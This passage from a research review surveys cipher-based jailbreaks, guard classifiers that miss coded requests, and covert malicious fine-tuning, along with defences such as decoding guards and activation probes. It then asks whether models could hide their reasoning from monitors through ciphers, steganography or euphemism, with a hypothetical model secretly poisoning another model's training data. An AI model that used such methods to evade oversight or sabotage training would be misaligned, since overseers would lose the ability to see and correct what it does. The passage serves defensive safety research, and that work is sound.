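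The 2023 finding that unfamiliar ciphers don't work no longer holds. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, September 2026) reported that frontier models can learn a private cipher without fine-tuning and that their safeguards are weaker when they use it. Developers can't train against such ciphers one by one, because there are too many ways to rearrange the alphabet. One defence is to make models reason before they answer, because they then tend to write out the request in plain English, where their safety training applies. This makes every reply slower and more expensive, and it doesn't help a separate classifier that sees only the coded messages. Rivasseau therefore also proposes a classifier that detects attempts to communicate covertly, whether or not they are harmful, and suggests that developers treat its warnings as minor so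 that innocent users don't lose their accounts.

### Classifiers that check requests and replies

Many developers put a second model, often called a guard or classifier, between the user and the main model. It labels each request or reply as safe or unsafe, and the system blocks those labeled unsafe. Guards are usually small because they have to check everything, which makes them vulnerable to codes. Wei and colleagues warned that a filter weaker than the model it protects can't flag harmful text written in a code that only the stronger model can read.

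In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in 19 kinds of coded or altered text. Neither guard blocked more than two of the 100 harmful requests in any real cipher. One guard's base model couldn't decode 12 of the 19 kinds at all, and the other's couldn't decode 14, so the guards probably couldn't read them either. The guards also showed little sign of reacting to text because it was coded, so they apparently let through what they didn't understand.

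A guard could also decode a harmful request and still pass it. More safety training can help a guard that misclassifies requests it has decoded, but a guard that can't decode them needs a better decoder. To distinguish these failures, Zhang and colleagues trained activation probes to recognise harmful requests in plain text, then applied them to the guard's activations on coded text. The probes suggested that Llama Guard recognised 77% of the harmful requests in one shift cipher, though it blocked none. But its base model couldn't decode that cipher, so Zhang and colleagues think the probe had picked up surface features of the text instead of its meaning.

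With stricter controls, text with invisible characters mixed in was the clearest case of a guard reading a harmful request and still passing it. Llama Guard did this with about 8 of 100 requests and WildGuard with 7, and both blocked most of the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the guards failed to read the real ciphers, since this kind of probe might miss information that a guard represents in another way.

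When a guard model can't read a code, a program can decode the text first. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds this step to Llama Guard. The program checks each request for base64, then for Zulu, a language that many guards read poorly, and otherwise tries every shift of the alphabet until the result looks like English. The guard then judges the decoded text. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard to recognise other kinds of jailbreak. Across ten attack types, the system blocked 94% of harmful requests, while the best existing guard tested blocked 58%.

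Fine-tuning contributed more to the improvement than decoding did. Removing it reduced the share of requests blocked by 35 percentage points, while removing decoding reduced it by 19. The system's combined score implies that it wrongly blocked about 1% of harmless requests, but those requests were in ordinary language, so the figure doesn't measure how often it blocks harmless coded text. In principle, decoding first should keep the system from blocking such text merely because it is encoded, since a harmless base64 string becomes a harmless sentence. The larger limitation is the range of ciphers the system can decode. A program can try all 25 shifts of the alphabet in an instant but not every substitution table, and Yang and colleagues don't attempt to break any cipher harder than a shift.

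Developers can also check the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier for requests and another for replies. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and used about 23% more computation. A classifier that sees only the reply can recognise base64, because base64 decodes the same way in any context. It has more trouble when the reply makes sense only alongside the request, for example when the user has told the model to replace dangerous words with innocent ones.

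In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had a single classifier judge the reply together with the request. Red-teamers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. That is about half the rate, although the new rate is based on only two cases. The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old system. To reduce this, the researchers added a probe that screens every conversation using activations the main model has already computed, and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that includes a larger classifier. This version uses less than a fortieth of the single classifier's compute and flags 0.05% of real traffic.

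In theory, such a probe suits coded requests because it reads the activations of the model that has to understand the request, so it doesn't need a separate ability to decode. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this for ciphers. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found one attack that drew answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert testers outside the bounty programme eventually found attacks that worked across questions against an earlier two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

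Developers had some further protection because complicated codes made a model's answers worse. In the same study, two attacks that disguised both requests and replies reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this protection is disappearing. They tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five tests of mainly biological knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. In transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the task (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku couldn't.

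Zhu and colleagues also sent 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak to see whether Anthropic's deployed classifier would block the exchange. Complex ciphers got past the classifier between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third. Most other jailbreaks almost never got past it. The strongest attack used no cipher and got past at least 92% of the time with almost no loss of capability.

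These rates look worse than the red-teaming results from January, but they measure something easier. An exchange that the classifier doesn't block may still contain a refusal or a useless answer, while the red-teamers had to get detailed answers to a whole set of questions. The results still show that a classifier can miss complex ciphers and that the attacker's losses shrink as models improve. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on those losses when arguing that a model is safe.

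### Cipher attacks on fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data through an online service. An attacker can use this to create mismatched generalization on purpose, by teaching the model a code that its safety training never covered.

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 to act on harmful requests written in a code, using early access that OpenAI had given them to test its fine-tuning service. Every training example looked harmless by itself. The model acted on 99% of harmful requests in the code but behaved normally in plain English, so a safety test in English would not have revealed the problem. Inspecting the training data and filtering the model's inputs and outputs also failed to reveal it. The model was less capable when answering in the code, but it still did better on a standard science test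 than large open models did in plain English.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for comparing defences. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B on seven ciphers with harmful content, and other copies on harmless data such as general questions and protein functions. The table shows the range of results across the ciphers and the harmless datasets.

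| Defence | Harmful coded requests detected | Accuracy with harmlessly fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard moderation filter | 0–0.2% | 66–99.8% |
| Separate frontier model, told to watch for codes | 46–100% | 83–99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87–99.9% | 86–99.9% |
| Activation probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The separate frontier model did well on codes that look like gibberish, but it missed more than half of the requests in one code that hides the message in ordinary-looking lines, and about a fifth in another. The fine-tuned model did better on both, but an attacker who controls its training could also teach it to give false answers about its input. The probe takes little compute to run, and it detected 99.5% of requests in a type of cipher it hadn't seen in training. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly, but adding a single family of ciphers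 to its training data improved it greatly.

All of the coded requests in the benchmark were harmful, so a probe could get a perfect score by flagging anything in code. The false lead in Zhang and colleagues' study shows how easily a probe can pick up the wrong feature. The probe was at least 99.9% accurate on the harmless models that worked with proteins, whose sequences are also long strings of letters, so it probably doesn't react to all strange text. But the benchmark can't show whether a customer who fine-tunes a model to process harmless coded records could still use that model. Youstra and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it.

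### Does greater capability widen the gap or narrow it?

Wei and colleagues argued that scaling alone would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because a larger model learns more codes and its safety training may not cover them. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself. Handa and colleagues went further, claiming that models become easier to exploit as they get better at deciphering codes.

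The evidence clearly supports the first half of this argument, that more capable models understand more requests. It gives much less support to the second half, that they are less likely to refuse the requests they understand. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the weaker model seems to have been at least as willing to answer when it could follow the conversation. Handa and colleagues note that when two models decoded a code about equally well, the bigger one tended to be safer. In one unfamiliar code that all four of their models could mostly read, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unsafe replies, at 40%, and the smaller Llama had the highest, at 88%. Part of that difference also appeared in plain English, so it may reflect better safety training in general.

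The danger from any one code, then, probably rises as models learn to read it and falls if developers train against it. Base64 roughly followed this course, from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 34% for GPT-4 and 10% for GPT-4o, although the last figure comes from a different set of requests. But people can always invent new codes, and each generation of models can read some that the previous one couldn't. The most important question is therefore whether refusals carry over to codes that no developer has trained against. GPT-4o's results suggest that they carried over only partly in 2024, and the finding about private ciphers suggests the same of some frontier models in 2026. Nobody seems to have measured understanding and refusal separately on the same requests, using newly invented codes and several generations of models.

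Some defences should improve along with the models. A model that reasons in plain English before it answers puts the request into a form its safety training covers, and a probe on its activations can use whatever the model has decoded. A small separate guard does not benefit in this way, so it falls further behind with each new model unless its developer upgrades it too. A failed defence also matters more with a stronger model, which loses less of its ability when it works in encoded text and so gives the attacker a better answer.

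## Can a model think usefully in coded text, and would it start to without being told?

Reasoning in strange forms of text can help models somewhat, but the models tested so far reason much worse in a cipher than in plain English. Part of the help comes from having any tokens before the answer, whatever they mean. Training can unintentionally push a model's reasoning away from ordinary English. So far this has produced mixed languages, odd words and abbreviations. No published report seems to describe a deployed model that began to reason in ROT13, base64 or another code found on the web without being told to.

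### Translating a code is easier than computing in it

A model that translates "six minus twenty-five minutes is five thirty-five" into ROT13 is given all the content and only has to replace each letter. It could translate the false statement "six minus twenty-five minutes is nine o'clock" just as well.

A model that reasons in ROT13 has to work out what to say while encoding it, with no existing plaintext to convert. Suppose it is calculating a departure time and has written "fvk zvahf gjragl-svir zvahgrf vf". To continue, it has to recognise the coded numbers as six and twenty-five, subtract, and spell the result as "svir guvegl-svir". In plain English, the same layers would have to do little more than subtract. If a later step uses the departure time, the model has to decode its own text again.

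Mistakes also do more damage. A model can often use the usual patterns of English to repair a badly decoded sentence, but those patterns don't help it catch a wrong number, because "four thirty-five" and "five thirty-five" are both normal English. The wrong number then carries into every later step.

A high decoding score doesn't show that a model can think in a cipher. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to reason in ciphers, and Fang and Marks had to train a model to reason in ROT13 because prompting open models did not work.

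### Measuring how much the coded text helps

Accuracy with coded reasoning means little by itself, because a model may solve many of the problems without writing anything. A more useful number compares the gain from coded reasoning with the gain from plain reasoning:

useful share = (accuracy with coded reasoning − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with plain reasoning − accuracy with none)

A share of 1 means the code works as well as English, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative share means it lowers accuracy. For example, if a model gets 40% of problems right with no reasoning, 50% with coded reasoning and 90% with plain reasoning (invented figures), its useful share is (50 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.2.

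Even that may overstate how much the model gets from the content of the code. A transformer runs all its layers for every token, and later tokens can use the results. A row of dots between the question and the answer therefore lets the model do more computation, even though the dots, which researchers call filler tokens, carry no information. If the filler is fixed in advance, the model can't use it as working memory, as it can with real reasoning, and can only do more computation in parallel.

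The table adds a filler condition to the invented example, with as many tokens as the coded reasoning.

| Before the answer | Accuracy | Gain over nothing | Share of the gain from plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 0 points | 0 |
| Meaningless filler | 47% | 7 points | 0.14 |
| Coded reasoning | 50% | 10 points | 0.20 |
| Plain reasoning | 90% | 50 points | 1 |

Filler alone gives seven of the ten points, so most of the gain came from extra computation. That leaves at most three points, a share of 0.06, for the content of the coded text. A gap that small could also be chance. Distinguishing 50% from 47% with 95% confidence takes about 2,200 questions in each condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same questions.

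Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. It got 45% right when it had to answer at once, 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer, and 90.6% with written reasoning. The list of numbers therefore has a useful share of 0.13. A cipher that brought the model to 51% would have the same share, even if the model had written nothing useful in it.

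The measure divides by the gain from plain reasoning, so it fails when that gain is very small. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of problems with five to seven arithmetic operations without any written reasoning, which leaves a possible gain of at most 0.2 points. Testers need problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. These are getting harder to find because models can do more and more without writing, as the UK's AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

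### One week of experiments with constrained reasoning

In 2026 a group at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published a one-week project in which they asked Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to reason in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary, or in numbers only. The tasks were MorehopQA, whose questions require chaining several facts, and the arithmetic set from Greenblatt's study. The group scaled the scores so that 0% meant performance with no reasoning and 100% meant performance with unconstrained reasoning, which is the same measure as the useful share.

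The models did better under every constraint than with no reasoning, except when they could reason only in numbers, which the group tested only on MorehopQA. In that condition, the models often gave an intermediate number as the answer. The two models differed a good deal in how well they handled the constraints, and the group could not explain why.

When a model broke a rule, the group deleted the offending text and checked whether the answer was still right. This keeps forbidden words from helping, but it also leaves gaps in the reasoning, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the deletions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) instead measured how often models follow such rules, and found that their ability to do so was low.

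None of these constraints is a code, since anyone can read reasoning in rhyme, for example. The group's emoji test comes closer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, school-level word problems and blocked every token that wasn't an emoji. Blocking tokens requires access to the scores a model gives each token, which companies don't offer for their leading models. Emoji reasoning also beat no reasoning, at least before the group filtered out replies they couldn't split into reasoning and answer. Blocking the other tokens gave almost the same accuracy as just asking for emojis, so the occasional stray words did not account for the gain.

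The emojis don't seem to have helped the model reason much either. In a few transcripts they corresponded to the problem, but the group found little evidence that this was common or that it improved the answers.

Their best guess is that putting thoughts into an allowed form competes with solving the problem for the same computation, and takes up more of it as the form gets stranger. This fits the ROT13 subtraction above. They think constrained reasoning still beat no reasoning because almost any string of tokens gives a model more computation. In support, they found that both leading models did better on word problems and MorehopQA when the prompt was repeated several times.

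They also mention that a model may do better when told to reason than when told to answer at once, even if it writes the same amount. The project had no filler condition of matching length and wording, so it can't separate these explanations. Its results are decent evidence that a model can benefit from heavily restricted text, but almost no evidence that it can store intermediate steps in a cipher.

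### What filler tokens can and can't do

The ARENA group's explanation depends on filler results like Greenblatt's. Models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler, and Claude 3 Opus was the first for which Greenblatt measured a gain from filler or from repeating the problem. For Opus 4.5, the content of the added text made little difference. It got 51% of the competition problems right after counting, 50% after dots, 51% after 300 words of dummy Latin, and 51% when the prompt repeated the problem five times.

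For other models, the kind of extra text matters more. On the arithmetic set, GPT-5.2 rose from 25% to 33% when it saw the problem ten times, but only to 26% with filler, which could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53% to 68% with repeats and fell to 32% with filler. A tester who used only counting as a control would conclude that extra tokens don't help GPT-5.2, and might then credit a cipher with a gain that any suitable text would give. It would be safer to try several kinds of extra text and compare the cipher with the one that helps most.

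Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | Four-digit multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
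| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The largest gain from filler was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. But researchers can't write the start of the model's reply through its interface, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have distorted that result. They also found that filler helped little compared with written reasoning on the same problems.

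How the model uses the extra tokens isn't settled. *Reading Between the Dots* found that filler helped open models when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question. This suggests that the models were working on the question while they processed the dots. But Baherwani and colleagues found that, on multiplication without worked examples, Qwen3-235B still gained from filler when they prevented the filler positions from using anything before them. In that case filler must help in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spreads its attention. This doesn't matter much for the useful share, since the gain doesn't come from the filler's meaning in either case.

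Filler could plausibly explain the whole emoji result. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the smaller ones tended to do better with almost any added token, although the best token and number of tokens varied by model.

Filler can also help a model do a second calculation that doesn't appear in the text. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It followed the rule for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its multiplication stayed as accurate. With harder rules, such as one about the remainder after dividing by three, filler made no significant difference. So filler allowed only very simple hidden work, and a model with a longer plan would have to write something down.

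### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally. For a model to adopt a code on its own, it would have to use it at least occasionally, and those attempts would have to receive more reward than attempts without it.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clean case, because its training placed almost no limits on the reasoning. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model made 16 attempts at each question. It received a reward for a right answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper tags. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

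advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage became more likely. The model's score on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training text, which was in several languages but mainly English and Chinese.

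The training penalised the model for differing from a reference version of itself, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The model could therefore drift a little from each of about 26 references in turn and end up far from where it started.

Pretraining on ROT13 may not lead a model to reason in ROT13, even though pretraining on Chinese can lead to reasoning in Chinese. One reason is that the model would first have to try it. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so a habit with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each attempt would almost certainly never have appeared. A switch to Chinese can begin with one Chinese word in an English sentence, which is common in web text, but people hardly ever write one useful word of ROT13 in the middle of an argument.

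The other reason is accuracy. In the invented example, coded attempts are right half the time and plain ones 90% of the time. If one attempt in a group of 16 used the code, its answer would get an average reward of 0.5, against a group mean of 0.875, so training would usually make the code rarer. This would change only if the model became about as accurate in the code as in English. Mixing languages doesn't seem to reduce accuracy in this way. When DeepSeek later rewarded R1 for the share of its words in the target language, performance got slightly worse. A chain of thought in ROT13 would score close to zero on that reward, so the reward would also discourage ciphers.

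*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding a model for its answers is not enough to ensure that its written reasoning affects the answer or that a reader can verify the reasoning. A model could therefore write reasoning that plays no part in its answer, which would mislead an overseer without encoding anything.

Odd words are the best-documented sign of drift in deployed models. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, found what it calls "non-standard language" in the reasoning of GPT-5. In November 2025 it found further examples in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with limited evidence that they were rarer there. One passage of that model's reasoning, about choosing among ready-made solutions to programming problems, includes the remark that some might be invalid "due to banned crates or code illusions". Crates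 are packages of code in Rust. "Code illusions" is not an established term, but here it seems to mean code that only looks valid.

OpenAI told METR that it had not directly pressured this model to hide misaligned reasoning, so the odd wording probably has another cause. One possible cause is a reward that doesn't constrain the wording. METR had reasoning from only 81 runs and drew no firm conclusions. The passages it published are clipped and sometimes strange, but a patient reader can follow most of them.

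### Pressure to be brief

Developers may also reward short reasoning to save money. The ARENA group tried this on the small Qwen model. The model soon learned to shorten the names in word problems to single letters, and it used another letter or a symbol when two names would have clashed. It did the same on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The group doesn't count this as encoded reasoning, because anyone who has the question can see what each letter stands for.

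A reward for brevity discourages the common web codes, because coded text takes more tokens than plain English. On the meeting problem, a model could save tokens by writing "6:00−25=5:35", which is shorter than the English sentence and still readable.

It isn't clear that brevity makes reasoning harder to follow. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems under different length limits, and tighter limits made its reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead rewarded models for writing more. The extra length didn't help in most settings, and on one task the model filled it with long, repetitive procedures. Both papers used ordinary amounts of pressure, and a much stronger reward for brevity might still produce unreadable shorthand.

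Baherwani and colleagues set up a more direct temptation. They gave Qwen3-235B two school maths problems at once and rewarded it for solving the second with as little visible reasoning as possible. The penalty was the second problem's share of all the reasoning:

penalty = length of reasoning on problem 2 / length of all reasoning

The model could have lowered the penalty by hiding work on the second problem inside its reasoning on the first, but it padded the first instead. With 100 tokens on each problem, the penalty is 0.5, and stretching the first to 900 tokens lowers it to 0.1. When the researchers deleted the reasoning on the first problem, accuracy on the second didn't fall, so nothing useful was hidden there. The formula made padding very easy, which limits what we can infer about better-designed rewards, but the result suggests that a model under pressure will find simple tricks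 well before it works out a code.

Developers who want reasoning that is shorter than English can also design a medium for it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in special tokens that aren't words. These tokens can take on any meaning that proves useful in training, so they don't have to encode letters. An overseer would have no table for decoding them, and a model's ability to use them wouldn't depend on its fluency in web codes.

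### Penalties on what the reasoning says

A third kind of pressure comes from punishing particular content in the chain of thought, for example because a developer doesn't want users to see a model consider cheating. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised small models for using certain words. The models learned to use substitutes and kept relying on them to solve the task. In one experiment, they also replaced words that training had never penalised.

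This pressure gives a model a reason to hide meaning and not just to save space, so it is the likeliest of the three to produce encoded reasoning. The ARENA group reached the same view after its own length experiment. But it doesn't follow that the model would pick a cipher. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty for plain reasoning is c. With the invented accuracies from before, the average rewards are:

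```
plain reasoning       0.90 − c
coded reasoning       0.50
filler                0.47
no reasoning          0.40
```

The code beats plain reasoning only if the penalty c is above 0.4, which is heavy. If the penalty depends on a few words, the model can replace just those and keep nearly all of its 0.90. Enciphering everything is worthwhile only when the penalty applies to the meaning, however the model words it, and even then the code earns just 0.03 more than filler. A grader that can recognise meaning in any wording is probably a capable language model, and such models can usually read ROT13.

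Baherwani and colleagues also tried a penalty of this kind. GPT-4o read Qwen's reasoning on the first problem and penalized any content related to the second. Qwen responded with empty text and still got 96.5% of the second problems right. It got 94.4% right when the researchers removed that text, so hidden reasoning could have helped very little. The result would mean more if the model needed the reasoning text from the first problem to solve the second.

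### What a ready-made code would add

A model that invents a private code has to learn to write and read it at the same time, because writing it brings no reward until the model can read it. The ARENA group encountered this problem when they rewarded Qwen for answering correctly with as much of its reasoning as possible in emojis. They hoped it would learn to represent five apples as five apple emojis, but it kept repeating the emojis from the example in its prompt and developed no scheme.

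Web text removes much of this obstacle. A model that learned ROT13 in pretraining can already read and write it, and seems to map the coded words to the same internal representations as their English equivalents. If coded reasoning became advantageous, a model would probably start with a code it had learned from the web, much as R1-Zero used languages it already knew. Filtering out these codes or testing for them could matter, because a model fluent in one might skip the stage at which a new code is useless.

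But even a model fluent in the code writes more tokens and makes more mistakes at each step than it would in shorthand or in English with a few words changed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at one alternative, reasoning without any written steps, as pretraining improves. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at shaping its chain of thought on request. This second finding could make coded reasoning more feasible for a model told to use it, but it doesn't show that a model would start without being told.

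The lack of a documented case fits this analysis, but it is weak evidence because developers keep most raw reasoning private and outsiders see only small samples. Even if none of METR's 81 runs contained coded text, the true rate among such runs could plausibly be as high as about 4%. The base64 blocks of encrypted reasoning that programmers receive don't count, since the model didn't encode them itself. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, found that today's models often reason in readable text. It predicts that many of the properties oversight relies on, including this one, will come under pressure as developers scale up training.

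## Does fluency in codes from the web make a model's reasoning harder to monitor?

Fluency in codes from the web has probably not made models' reasoning much harder to monitor so far. Coded reasoning would get past a monitor only if four conditions held at once, and the evidence for most of them is weak. Codes from the web are also easier for overseers to deal with than a language that a model invents during training. The more pressing concern is that models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing down any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with nothing to read.

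UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release.) For fluency in a code to make a model's chain of thought less useful to a monitor, all of these must hold:

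1. The model can write the code.
2. Reasoning in the code helps the model reach its answer.
3. The model uses the code instead of plain language.
4. The monitor neither reads the code nor flags it.

Since all four must hold, the risk can't be greater than the chance of the least likely one.

### How the four conditions hold up

Seeing a code in web text helps a model learn to write in it. In early 2025 an alignment researcher fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and some medium-sized Anthropic models on text in an encoding that replaced each letter with a name and hardly exists online. The training text included no translations. After about 160 million tokens, counting repeats, the models' output still decoded mostly to gibberish. The same training worked much better with base64 and with scrambled alphabets, which are common on the web. These were quick experiments, and the researcher could not fully explain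 the result. Awkward tokenization doesn't seem to explain the difference, because base64 with a space after every character splits into equally awkward tokens and was still easier to learn than the name encoding.

A much bigger obstacle is that models tested so far reason far worse in a cipher than in English. However, a model could work on its assigned task in English and encipher only the few lines about a side plan, so it would lose accuracy only on those lines. But a short coded passage in the middle of English text is easy to notice.

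There is still no documented case of a deployed model choosing to reason in a code unprompted, and the usual training rewards mostly favour plain language or shorthand.

The last condition can fail even when a monitor can't read a passage, because the monitor can still flag it. A developer could hold back any action that follows unreadable text until someone has decoded the text. This works only if the monitor flags unreadable text as suspicious, and the small guard models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly did not.

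### Why a web code worries overseers less than a private language

The researcher who ran the fine-tuning experiments was somewhat worried about models reasoning in obscure codes from the web, but much less than about a new language emerging in training. If a code is on the web, some people can already translate it, so staff at an AI company could notice it and learn it. A little fine-tuning would probably also teach a strong base model, one that has only been pretrained, to translate it. But the model under suspicion might be the only one fluent in a language that emerged in training.

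The researcher also thought that reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce a private language soon, because it teaches a model far less than pretraining does. By a rough estimate, not a measurement, DeepSeek V3, the base of R1-Zero, can't be compressed much below 10 gigabytes, while about one megabyte of transcripts would capture what R1-Zero learned from reinforcement learning, a ratio of 10,000 to one. Another forum user, also estimating rather than measuring, thought the ratio was nearer 1,000 to one for learning languages, in which case a reinforcement learning run of about 10^27 operations might be enough to produce a private language.

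Others objected that the experiments tested the wrong kind of code. They argued that reinforcement learning would lead a model to whatever encoding came easily, perhaps by mixing several human languages and then coining words from parts of them, rather than force an arbitrary one on it. The researcher accepted that this made unreadable reasoning slightly more plausible, but still expected a base model to be able to follow it, because each step toward the new code would have to be easy to understand before the model being trained had any reason to take it.

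The researcher also forecast, with 70% confidence, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro would be able to understand the topics in more than 99% of the chains of thought of ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. The forecast excluded models deliberately trained or prompted to be hard to understand.

Nobody seems to have tested this with the three named models, but the public evidence is consistent with it. The passages METR published from OpenAI's models were odd but mostly understandable. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's work on oversight, expressed the personal view that overseers could usually still catch deliberate misbehaviour, for instance by reading the chain of thought. But outsiders have seen too little raw reasoning to confirm a figure as high as 99%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a single model's chains of thought are impossible to understand,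 they would need to read about 300 chosen at random and understand all of them.

The forecast was also narrow. It was about understanding the topic of a passage, which is easier than following its argument, and a model that writes nothing can't provide evidence against the forecast. It has therefore probably held so far, but it could prove entirely correct even if monitoring gets worse.

### Weaker monitors, agreed codes and euphemisms

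The reassuring argument assumes that the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors. Monitors are often weaker, to save money, and might not be able to read a cipher that the strongest model learned from a few web pages. But AISI says it is typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another, so this gap isn't inevitable. In an October 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra decoded 44 of 50 images in which Claude Fable 5.1 had hidden messages, so one company's model can sometimes read what another company's model has hidden.

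Another objection is that a prompt can set up a code, so the code need not come from the web or from training. Rivasseau found that frontier models can learn a private cipher this way, so a user or another AI agent could give a model a code with no public table. A monitor that sees the whole conversation would also see the rule, and could learn the cipher too if it is as capable as the model. Such codes are therefore most dangerous when the monitor is weaker than the model or sees only part of the exchange, such as the reasoning without the earlier messages.

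A model may be able to hide its plans with euphemism instead of a code. Suppose a model working as a safety researcher plans to poison another model's training data. In its reasoning it could call this "research on data quality", and its notes on which mistakes ruin a dataset would look much the same whether it meant to avoid the mistakes or make them. The forecaster thought euphemism was probably the best general strategy for evading a monitor, but still a fairly weak one, because most harmful side tasks look nothing like the assigned work. Unlike a cipher, though, euphemism barely reduces the model's accuracy and leaves no strange text for the monitor to notice.

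### How well models control what their reasoning shows

To use a code or a euphemism on purpose, a model must be able to shape its own chain of thought, an ability researchers call controllability. In March 2026 OpenAI published CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that measure it. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower case or avoiding certain words. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

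The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their reasoning often included remarks that they were breaking the rule, but they kept breaking it. Telling the models they were being monitored raised scores slightly. OpenAI also used an automated search for prompts that improve control, but the gains mostly disappeared with new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words. A model that can't reliably write its reasoning in lower case seems unlikely to be able to write it in cipher while solving a hard problem.

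Longer reasoning lowered the scores, as expected if a model has some chance of slipping in every stretch of text. For example, if that chance is 1% per hundred words (an invented figure), a model gets through 1,000 words without a slip about 90% of the time, but 30,000 words only about 5% of the time.

By December the evidence was less reassuring. AISI's latest technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when AISI explicitly told them to, although they still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The technical report has no data on how often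 models do this in ordinary use.

In March, OpenAI found that controllability fell by more than a factor of ten while a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, went through reinforcement learning on maths. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November that reinforcement learning and model-written training text can also increase controllability. These results may be compatible, since training only on maths gives a model no practice at following instructions about style, whereas a broader mix of tasks might. Early experiments with open models also suggest that control is trainable, because fine-tuning on one set of instructions about reasoning improved scores on a different set.

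### Reasoning that never gets written down

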